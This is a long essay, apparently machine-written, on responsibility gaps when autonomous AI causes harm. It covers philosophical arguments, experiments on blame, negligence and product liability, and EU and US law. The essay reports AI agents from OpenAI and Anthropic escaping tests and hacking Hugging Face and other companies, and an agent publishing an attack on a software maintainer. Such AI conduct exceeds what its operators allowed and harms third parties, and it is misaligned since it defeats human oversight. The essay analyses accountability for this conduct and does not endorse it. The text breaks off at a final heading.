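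Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons is wrong. In his view, a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for each death, because killing people without that responsibility treats them like vermin. He accepts that some accidental deaths are nobody's fault, but he rejects a weapon that typically causes such deaths.

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that the military chain of command already provides a way to assign responsibility. Sparrow considers each candidate separately, but each could deserve some of the blame even if none deserves all of it. His argument about the officer is also open to doubt, because she controlled the decision to launch even though she did not control the choice of target.

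Sparrow compares his robots to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but too immature to bear responsibility themselves. The comparison can support the opposite conclusion, because most people blame a commander who sends children into battle, and blame him more if they kill civilians. Sparrow could answer that the blame is for using children at all, not for each killing. Even if that is so, the commander still bears a great deal of blame.

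### Four gaps and a care robot

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the responsibility gap consists of at least four connected problems, some with technical causes and others with organisational ones. A single accident can involve all of them. Suppose a city runs a nursing home where a robot lifts residents out of bed. The robot adjusts its speed with experience and injures fewer people than the nurses used to, but one day it turns too quickly and breaks an old man's hip.

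The culpability gap is the one Matthias described. Perhaps nobody deserves blame, because the company tested the robot properly, the nurse followed her instructions, and the manager bought a machine with a better record than his staff.

The moral accountability gap concerns how people explain events to one another. The man's daughter asks the nurse why it happened. The nurse was standing beside the bed and feels she owes an answer, but she has no idea why the robot turned the way it did, and the engineers may not know either.

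The public accountability gap concerns what officials owe to citizens. The city council has to justify how it treats people in its care, but the councillors cannot explain how the robot balances speed against safety, and the contract may allow the company to keep that secret.

The active responsibility gap arises before anyone gets hurt. The robot had been turning a little faster each week. The nurses assumed the company was watching for such changes, and the company assumed the nurses would report them, so nobody saw monitoring the robot as their job.

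Closing one gap may leave another open. A perfect record of the robot's reasoning would give the daughter her explanation without showing that anyone had done wrong. But if the manager assigns a nurse to check the robot's speed every week, he closes the active responsibility gap and also narrows the culpability gap, because a nurse who skips the check is then at fault. Much of the problem may come from managers who never assigned anyone to check the machines, rather than from how clever the machines are.

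### Is there a gap, and would it matter?

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) describes his alternative as corrective, forward-looking responsibility. In the nursing home, people would focus on fixing whatever went wrong, for instance by limiting the robot's speed, so that it doesn't hurt the next resident. This is sensible, but it doesn't answer whether anyone is to blame for the first injury. Matthias could agree that the engineers should fix the robot and still say that nobody deserves blame for the broken hip.

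*Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by considering attitudes such as anger. It is pointless to be angry at a car for breaking down, and the paper defends the same detached attitude towards AI systems, so that they do not undermine how people ascribe responsibility. This is a good reason not to blame the robot, but it does not show that there is always a person to blame instead.

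Peter Königs, another philosopher, asks why a responsibility gap would be a problem. Tibebu and Shemtaga report that he expects existing institutions to cope with whatever uncertainty remains. People already live with harms that are nobody's fault, such as deaths from lightning. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm and loses it in a hole. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, so nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. If the care robot does prevent injuries, it seems perverse to object that nobody is to blame for those that remain, since the daughter is unlikely to wish that a careless nurse had hurt her father instead, just so that she had someone to resent.

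One answer to Königs is that blame deters carelessness. A company that knows nobody will blame it may take less care, and may even choose a machine to avoid blame. Compensation laws can provide some of the missing deterrence. Danaher describes a "retribution gap", in which people still want to punish someone although nobody deserves it, and that desire may lead them to blame a scapegoat. Königs' question is also a weaker challenge to the other three gaps, because even if nobody is to blame for the broken hip, it matters that nobody can explain it and that nobody was watching the robot's speed.

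*Responsibility assignment won't solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence*, a 2022 article, goes further and doubts that "responsibility" is a useful term for these cases, because it hides moral differences that more specific terms would show. The four gaps partly support this, since "who is responsible?" can mean four different things in the same nursing home.

### Meaningful human control

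Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that designers should prevent responsibility gaps by keeping machines under "meaningful human control". *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains the two conditions for such control. The first, tracking, requires the machine's behaviour to vary with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The care robot tracks a resident's frailty, for example, if it would lift her more slowly because of it. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the machine to understand what it can do and to be in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

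A machine can meet these conditions without anyone pressing a button. A robot could work all night unsupervised and still be under meaningful control, but a tired nurse who approves each lift without looking would provide very little control. A machine may also track immediate reasons but miss broader ones. Baum and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that brakes and yields perfectly but doesn't account for its owner's wish to get home safely rather than quickly.

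Tracing responsibility to a person is harder when a machine outperforms people. If nobody at the company or the nursing home can say what the robot will do in an unusual case, nobody meets the theory's condition, however well the robot performs on average. The theory then implies that someone should not have put the robot to work without knowing more about it. The theory works better as a standard for deciding whether to use a machine than as a way to decide who is to blame when a machine meets that standard and still hurts somebody.

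### Answering for the decision to deploy

Others hold that anyone who puts an unpredictable machine to work is responsible for what it does. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) suggests that a person could accept this responsibility in advance, in exchange for the prestige of an office, even though she cannot foresee the machine's actions. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) proposes a similar arrangement for medicine, in which the people involved share the responsibility.

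Baum and colleagues call their version "strict moral answerability". They imagine the head of a research group whose AI agent handles her correspondence, dozens of messages an hour. She cannot read them all without losing the benefit of the agent, but she can set rules beforehand about what it may do and when it must ask her, then inspect its records and improve the rules. Because she can take these precautions, she must answer for what the agent does even if she is not at fault.

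Their scheme also helps investigators work out which person or component was at fault. If the agent sends unpublished results to a journalist, its user may have forgotten to forbid it, or the developer's software may have translated her rule badly. The agent may also have had the right rule and broken it, or the user may have overlooked earlier leaks in the agent's records.

Answerability without fault may require the head of the group to explain, apologise and make amends, but it does not mean she did wrong. It therefore narrows the accountability gaps more than the culpability gap. It also exposes people to moral luck, because if two researchers take identical precautions, only one may have to answer for a leak.

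Deploying a machine that injures people is not always blameworthy. Suppose the nursing home does 50 lifts a day, or 18,250 a year, and the robot injures someone once in 10,000 lifts. The manager cannot predict which residents it will hurt, but he can predict nearly two injuries a year, so he cannot plead ignorance. But if nurses injured someone once in 2,000 lifts, there would be about nine injuries a year without the robot, so he was still right to use it.

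Matthias traced the gap in responsibility to unpredictability, but here it arises because the machine is better than people. Somebody can usually be blamed for using a machine that is worse than the people it replaces. But if the machine is clearly better and its makers have taken reasonable care, the remaining injuries may be nobody's fault, and it seems better to admit this than to blame someone anyway.

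This excuse does not cover everything a capable machine does. For example, OpenAI can deserve blame for resuming its tests after warning signs, even if nobody could have predicted that its agents would attack Hugging Face.

It can also be unclear who deployed the machine. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers a user who gives an AI agent a legal goal, which the agent pursues by hiring people online to carry out parts of a crime. The workers may not know what they are taking part in, the user asked for nothing illegal, and the developer may not know of the user or the workers.

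### Overruling a better machine, or following it

A radiologist may overrule a better program when it is right or follow it when it is wrong. Whether she is to blame depends on what she knew at the time, how serious each mistake would be, and whether she could have checked further.

Suppose the hospital's program clears a patient, and one in 50 of the patients it clears has cancer. The radiologist notices a shadow that appears in half of the cancers the program misses but in only one in 200 healthy patients. The chance of cancer is now about two in three, so she should overrule the program, and ignoring the shadow would be a serious failure. If the shadow instead appeared in one in ten healthy patients, the chance of cancer would be only about 9%. The program would then probably be right, though a 9% chance of cancer may well justify another test.

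Families and investigators usually see only the cases that went badly. Among 100 patients with the more common shadow, about nine have cancer, and in each of those nine files a radiologist who followed the program appears to have ignored a warning. She spared the other 91 further tests, so they have no reason to complain. A fair judgement has to consider how she should treat all 100 patients.

A doctor can therefore be blameless for following a better system even when doing so leads to a death, unless she never looked at the scan or had information about the patient that the program lacked. She can also be blameless for overruling the system if she has a specific reason, such as the rarer shadow.

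Sparrow raises a harder case, in which a fighter pilot sees other aircraft only as icons that an AI system has labelled as friends or enemies. The pilot has seconds to act and no other way of telling them apart. If he acts on a wrong label, he has still made the final decision, but it is doubtful that he had the control Matthias's argument requires. More of the responsibility then belongs to the people who tested the system and chose to make him depend on it.

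### The moral crumple zone

People often blame someone like the pilot anyway. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator with only limited control can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

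One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft while trying to make sense of the instruments. The pilots made mistakes, but the automation had left them little practice in flying by hand at high altitude and then returned control to them in confusing conditions, much as Bainbridge would have predicted. Blaming only the pilots leaves out the people who designed this division of work between crew and automation.

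A crumple zone is the reverse of a responsibility gap, since somebody takes blame that she does not deserve. A gap can lead to a crumple zone, because an organisation that cannot find a culprit has a reason to blame someone anyway. Sparrow feared this would happen to the commanding officer. It could also happen under the proposal that an office-holder should accept responsibility in advance, if the post goes to a junior employee with no power to stop the machine. A fair arrangement would give the post to someone who can refuse to use the machine.

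### Whom people blame

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how ordinary people distribute blame. In their first experiment, 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking into bank accounts. Participants rated the user and the AI separately on scales from 0 to 100, giving the AI 78 for blame and the user 45. They also rated the AI as better able to foresee the outcome, at 68 compared with 38 for the user.

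The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself.

| What the AI decided | Blame for AI / user | Causal role of AI / user | Foresight of AI / user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the user ordered the hacking | 47 / 87 | 62 / 82 | 52 / 81 |
| The means: the user asked only for money | 74 / 50 | 80 / 51 | 69 / 42 |
| The goal and the means | 73 / 49 | 78 / 48 | 69 / 41 |

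Once the AI chose the means, also choosing the goal did not significantly change its causal rating. In further experiments, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. Participants then judged the human to be the greater cause, even where human and AI had done the same thing. When the story included the AI's developer, participants rated the developer as a major cause. This reduced the causal role they gave the user but not the AI's.

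That last result is evidence against the idea that people blame the AI only because nobody has mentioned the company. People apparently do blame the machine itself, but this does little for the victim, because a machine cannot pay compensation, apologise or suffer. Participants still rated the user's blame at about 50 out of 100, even though her request was innocent, so the machine's independence only partly excused her.

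All the experiments used the same invented crime, and the rating scales did not force participants to choose between culprits. The user was also not a supervisor, so the results do not test Elish's idea directly. The earlier studies that Carro and Lagnado review had conflicting results. People blamed automated cars more than the humans involved, but blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same farming decision, and judged humans and AI about equally in healthcare. These findings show whom people tend to blame, but they do not settle who deserves it.

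### The accountability horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga claim to prove mathematically that, beyond a certain point, nobody can allocate responsibility properly. They consider groups of people and AI agents that influence one another, and require any fair allocation to satisfy four axioms:

- Attributability: only those who causally affected an outcome bear responsibility for it.
- Foreseeability bound: nobody's share of the responsibility exceeds the probability with which they could foresee the outcome when they acted.
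- Non-vacuity: at least one participant has more than a trivial share.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1, so that no responsibility is left over.

The proof concerns feedback loops. An arrow runs from each participant to every participant its output influences. *C*_min is the smallest loop of arrows that contains at least one person and one machine, and |*C*_min| is the number of participants in it. A doctor and a diagnostic program that adapts to her corrections form a loop of size 2.

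Each machine also has a level of autonomy, which is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is how often it acts in ways its supervisor would not approve, and the second is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. A program that scores 0.9 and 0.8 has an autonomy of 0.72. Λ is the lowest autonomy among the machines in such mixed loops.

Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can foresee its joint result with a probability above 1 − Λ, because everyone's prediction depends on a machine they cannot fully predict. Nobody's share of responsibility can therefore exceed 1 − Λ (the foreseeability bound). Only members of the loop can hold a share (attributability), so the shares total at most |*C*_min|(1 − Λ), where |*C*_min| is the number of members. The shares must add up to 1 (completeness), which is impossible when Λ is greater than 1 − 1/|*C*_min|. This threshold,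 called the "accountability horizon", is 0.5 for a loop of two and 0.75 for a loop of four.

If Λ is 0.6, for example, the doctor and her program can each take at most 0.4 of the responsibility, so at least 0.2 is left over. One participant could bear all of the responsibility only if Λ were zero, and above the horizon even all the participants together could not.

The algebra is correct, but the axioms contain most of the conclusion. The foreseeability bound treats a probability as a share of blame. Suppose a man loads one chamber of a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at somebody. If the victim dies, the bound limits the man's responsibility to one sixth, and nobody else is responsible for the rest. The axioms therefore conflict even when no machine is involved and the culprit is obvious. Completeness is just as open to dispute, because anyone who accepts that some accidents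 are nobody's fault will reject it.

The claim about foresight also looks too strong. If a group of trading programs loses money on nine days out of ten, anyone can predict a loss with 90% confidence without understanding the programs. For groups below the horizon, the proof that a fair allocation exists assumes that the participants' probabilities of foresight add up to at least 1, which is nearly what it needs to show.

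Machines as well as people receive shares of responsibility. In a loop of two with Λ at 0.3, the doctor can bear at most 0.7 of the responsibility, so the program has to bear at least 0.3. Tibebu and Shemtaga count this as a legitimate allocation, but Sparrow would say that the program's share belongs to nobody. Where there is no loop, their theorem poses no obstacle to allocating responsibility at any level of autonomy. Sparrow's aircraft is left alone after launch, so it would apparently never reach the horizon, and the theorem therefore does not establish the responsibility gap that worried him.

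Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the result on 3,000 randomly generated groups and found no exceptions. They note that this checks only whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real systems. Their more realistic examples also use invented figures. A hospital with five doctors and three AI systems is at 0.175, far below the threshold of 0.667, while a trading firm is close to it at 0.621. Nobody has yet measured these quantities in a working organisation.

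Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the theorem's impossibility result does not apply if a group as a whole can be responsible for what its members jointly cause, as in some African and Confucian ethical traditions. Group responsibility fits many of the cases above, because it usually takes an organisation to build a powerful machine and put it to work. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple. A company can explain itself, apologise and change how it works, but blaming the company as a whole can shield the manager who ignored a warning.

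## Who pays and who is punished under the law

Courts can make somebody pay for a harm without deciding whether anyone deserves moral blame for it. The victim's lawyer looks for a person or company whose legal duty covers the harm. There are several such duties, each with its own test. In August 2026, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems, Stan (2026) wrote in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that the law has no clear answer. That is fair for AI agents, since courts have issued few rulings on them so far. But judges and juries have dealt with less capable machines for years, and they have usually held someone liable.

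### Negligence

People are negligent if they owe others a duty of care, take less care than a reasonable person would, and so cause harm. To decide how much care was reasonable, American courts sometimes use Judge Learned Hand's 1947 rule, which makes it negligent to omit a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent.

Suppose a firm's AI agent has a 2% chance each year of doing $1 million of damage to a stranger, and monitoring that costs $10,000 a year would cut the chance to 0.5%. Monitoring prevents an expected loss of $15,000 a year, so a firm that does without it is negligent. A firm that pays for it has taken reasonable care, and if the agent does the damage anyway, the stranger gets nothing. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* asks whether negligence is an adequate framework for agents whose risks reasonable care cannot eliminate.

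Defendants are also liable only for harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. This limit protects the maker of an unpredictable machine less than one might expect, because courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. A company that tests hacking agents can foresee that one might attack the wrong target, even if it can't predict which target or how. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable evidence of poor safeguards. Although Matthias treated unpredictability as a reason to excuse the maker, a jury may well decide that the maker should not have released an unpredictable machine.

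Negligence law also works poorly when the machine is better at the task than the person in charge. Courts compare a radiologist's conduct with what a reasonable radiologist would have done. If most of her colleagues follow a program that is usually right, she takes a legal risk whenever she overrules it, even with a good reason. She may then defer to it to protect herself, which defeats the purpose of having her check it.

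### Product liability and the Tesla verdict

Under product liability, the maker of a defective product can owe compensation even if it took reasonable care. The claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

A defect is hard to define in a machine that outperforms people. One wrong reading does not prove that the hospital's program is defective, since radiologists misread scans too. If a court compared the program with a competent radiologist, it would almost never find a superhuman program defective. If it instead asked whether the maker could have prevented the mistake with a better design at modest cost, a patient could win even if the program outperforms every doctor.

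The best-known recent case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, concerned Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that was not superhuman. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The car killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

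In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee, who had already settled with the victims. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict.

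The appeal partly concerns how much a maker must do about drivers who trust its system too much. The victims' side argues that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that the car was defective (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla replied on 9 November that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). If automation bias is predictable, a maker can foresee that some drivers will stop watching the road, so the driver's recklessness and the car's design could both have contributed to the crash, as the jury's split allowed.

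The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) has asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, partly because it objects to a legal duty to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla. Kuai Keji's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元* (2026) reports their argument that punitive damages this large discourage useful innovation, and that Florida law caps them at three times the compensation. Since Tesla's share of the compensation is $43 million, the cap would reduce the punitive damages to about $129 million and the total to about $172 million. A bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems failed in a Florida Senate committee in March 2026, though its sponsor could reintroduce it.

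### A company's own machine

An employer usually has to pay for harm its employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This rule is hard to apply to machines, because it depends on a wrong by the employee, and a machine cannot commit a legal wrong. Courts have taken the simpler approach of treating what the machine does as the company's own act.

Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares after his grandmother died. *Courts to Companies* (PYMNTS, 2026) recounts that the chatbot told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused to pay. It argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal member Christopher Rivers said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot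 was "a separate legal entity", called this "a remarkable submission", and in February 2024 awarded Moffatt C$812.02. *Courts to Companies* concludes that the ruling made companies liable for what their AI systems say. That goes too far, since the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, but its reasoning that the airline was responsible for its website, including the chatbot, is easy to apply to other cases.

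A German court reached a similar result in June 2026, holding Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, relates the ruling to an old distinction between carriers such as phone companies, which are not liable for what their customers say, and publishers such as newspapers, which are liable for what they print. The court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". It rejected the defences that users could check the answers and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court was right not to rely on users' checks, because people in experiments seldom reject wrong answers. The case concerned text, however, and a court dealing with an agent would have to consider actions that customers had not requested and employees had not seen.

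When an AI agent causes harm, two companies may be responsible, the provider that built it and the business that uses it. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large provider's terms now make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a term can settle which of the two companies pays, but anyone else harmed by the agent never agreed to it and can still sue the provider.

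The customer may also try to avoid the contract's limit on damages. Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical firm that tells its agent to buy ten chairs at $100 each. The agent gets stuck in a loop and buys one chair 1,000 times, so the firm owes $100,000 instead of $1,000. If the contract caps damages, the firm will probably claim that the agent's provider was grossly negligent, because gross negligence can lift the cap.

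Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, comes close to the provider's position. He argues that each component in a chain is responsible for what it accepts from the one before, so the agent's owner is ultimately responsible, and users who accept the terms take on every risk except serious bugs. This is a theory of how independent parts cooperate, not a statement of the law, and it puts most of the burden on the party that knows least about the system. Bruce Schneier would hold whoever releases the agent responsible. "You can't say 'not my fault, the dog went rogue,'" he told the Daily Caller News Foundation in *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*.

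Many American states make a dog's owner pay for a first bite, but in others the victim generally has to show that the owner was careless or knew the dog was dangerous. If the second rule applied to AI, a developer that had already seen its agents escape from a test would be much easier to hold liable than one that had not.

Sometimes nobody knows who runs an AI agent that harms someone. In February 2026, an agent using the name crabby-rathbun submitted code to the software project matplotlib. When the volunteer Scott Shambaugh rejected it under the project's ban on autonomous agents, the agent published a post attacking him by name. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) quotes a complaint from members of another project, SymPy, that no human would be held accountable in such cases. Defamation law covers attacks of this kind, but it does little for a victim who cannot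 find out who ran the agent.

### Criminal law and the death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel to take over if necessary. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking to keep it from interfering with Uber's self-driving system.

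Vasquez was looking down at her phone for much of the journey. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. It also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and failing to guard against their complacency. The company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one a few months before the crash.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, on undisclosed terms. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez faced a charge of negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and received three years' probation. She fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, though imperfectly, because she had more control than the term suggests and could probably have saved Herzberg by watching the road.

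This division is typical of criminal law. Most serious crimes require a guilty mind, such as intention or recklessness, or at least gross carelessness. It is easier to prove that one driver looked at her phone than that a company with many managers disregarded a risk. The software in Tempe was also clearly worse than an attentive person. If a car needed help only once in several years, hardly anyone could stay alert the whole time, so a lapse would be less blameworthy.

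AI agents make criminal intent harder to establish. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, planning to kill the Queen. He had told a Replika chatbot that he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed. When he told it his plan, the chatbot called the plan "very wise". Krook points out that under English law a person who said such things could probably be convicted as an accessory, since even slight encouragement can be enough. But an accessory must intend to assist or encourage the crime, and the law does not regard a chatbot as having a mind. Chail went to prison, and the court did not rule on whether Replika's maker was responsible.

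The July break-in at Hugging Face poses the same problem. Hacking laws generally punish people who knowingly enter a system without permission, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have meant the agents to break in. Krook proposes strict liability, which requires no guilty mind, for users and hired workers who take commonly known risks, and for developers whose systems harm the public. He rejects punishing the agent itself. In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to Dickinson Wright, it would expose both the companies that build agents and the businesses that run them to civil and criminal liability for hacking by their agents.

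Strict criminal liability would close the gap, but it can punish careful companies as well as reckless ones. A company that faces prosecution however much care it takes also has less reason to report incidents.

### What changes in Europe in December 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and settles a long-running dispute by stating that software, including AI, is a product. Makers of free open-source software are exempt if they supply it outside commercial activity.

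Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must take into account its ability to keep learning after it is sold. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. This counters the defence that the behaviour was unforeseeable. Manufacturers can still argue that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may restrict this defence.

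When the evidence is inside a neural network, proving a defect is often harder than deciding who should be liable for it. Courts will be able to order the maker to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. They must also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The maker can try to rebut either presumption.

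Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, such as death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. As a company, Hugging Face could not have used it. Even an individual whose data the agents had destroyed would probably have needed another kind of claim, because OpenAI was running an internal test and had not put the main model on the market.

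In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make such claims easier in cases that depend on fault. It would have let courts presume that a company's breach of its duties caused what its AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so 27 sets of national rules still govern these cases.

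Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is meant to prevent harm before anyone has to sue. It requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard the system's output and stop it. Manita and Amari note that the article requires the capacity to oversee, but no proof that the overseer understands anything. A hospital could therefore probably comply with a trained radiologist and a working stop button, even if she never catches a mistake. Manita and Amari point out that the software project LLVM is stricter, since it expects contributors to answer questions about AI-written code during review without consulting the AI.

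The duty was to start applying in August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The delay also affects compensation. Under the new liability directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question. For a year or more, claimants will be able to sue over an AI product but will not be able to rely on a breach of Article 14 to establish this presumption.

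### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study whether the most sophisticated autonomous robots should eventually become "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. Companies have no minds of their own, but they are already legal persons that can own money and pay damages. A robot with its own insurance fund could similarly pay a victim without anyone having to prove which engineer was at fault.

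More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics opposed the plan in an open letter in 2018. They thought it exaggerated what robots could do, and they argued that no existing kind of legal status fits robots. A robot with the status of a human being would acquire human rights, and the company model relies on people to direct the company and speak for it.

Opponents also feared that the new status would protect manufacturers. If a robot with a €1 million fund did €10 million of damage and it alone were liable, its victims would be left with €9 million in losses, while the maker would lose only what it had paid into the fund. If the victims could sue the maker for the rest, electronic personality would add little that compulsory insurance would not. Parliament itself abandoned the idea in 2020 and said that AI systems should have no legal personality.

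### American states, Singapore and the United Nations

In the United States, much of the new law comes from the states. California has banned employers from relying on AI alone to decide to fire someone, after its governor vetoed a broader bill in 2025. The word "alone" may leave the same loophole as "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR. Illinois has chosen audits instead. Their findings could later help a claimant show that a company knew about a fault, though an audit does not itself compensate anyone.

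Singapore published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can do and which systems it can reach, name the people accountable for it, and decide in advance which actions need human approval. It also warns about automation bias and recommends checking whether human oversight works, which goes further than most rules. But it is voluntary and creates no new right to compensation.

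Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade without agreeing on a binding treaty. In 2019, the states in the Geneva talks accepted the principle that people remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. This principle formally rejects Sparrow's responsibility gap but does not specify who is responsible for an attack that nobody ordered. Under existing law, commanders are responsible for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about, but a weapon does not count as a subordinate. The talks had until the end of 2026 to work out the elements of an agreement, but they proceed by consensus, so a single military power can block the result.

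### Who has answered for the agent attacks

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state calls the break-in at Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI says its agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed." Both accounts can be true, and the case may depend on which one the law treats as decisive.

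Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own warnings. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the attorney general points out that the company had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those warnings show that OpenAI knew of the risk, which makes the harm foreseeable. If California wins on this basis, other developers may decide it is safer to say less about risks. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

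California's claims against OpenAI rest on two old areas of law, unfair competition and public nuisance. The first applies because the state says OpenAI misled the public about its safety measures. The second covers conduct that harms a whole community, so the state can sue even though OpenAI had sold nobody the model. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK) reports that California wants court orders, the return of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of the roughly 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the two named OpenAI entities would together owe $400,000, which is very little for a company of that size. If each misled customer counted as a violation, each entity would owe $2.5 billion for every million customers. No court had ruled on any of this when the state filed.

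The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents in October. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, notes that the agency has not said whether it found any violation. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, dislikes talk of machines as actors. In remarks reported by The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, he said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. This answers the excuse that the AI did it, but it doesn't cover the harder case in which a tool does something it wasn't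 told to do. OpenAI had not told its agents to attack Hugging Face.

OpenAI has also appeared before the Australian parliament. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. A coalition of US state attorneys general demanded an explanation of the July attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

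Most of the other suits against OpenAI concern its chatbot. CNA reports that eight states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others, and that more than 30 suits followed a mass shooting in British Columbia. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Florida had sued in June, with claims including product liability and negligence. The Florida Attorney General asks the court to hold Sam Altman, the chief executive, personally liable. Few cases seek to hold someone so senior liable, and if this one succeeds, the outcome will differ considerably from that in Tempe, where the only person convicted was the employee in the car.

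### Can nobody be held to account?

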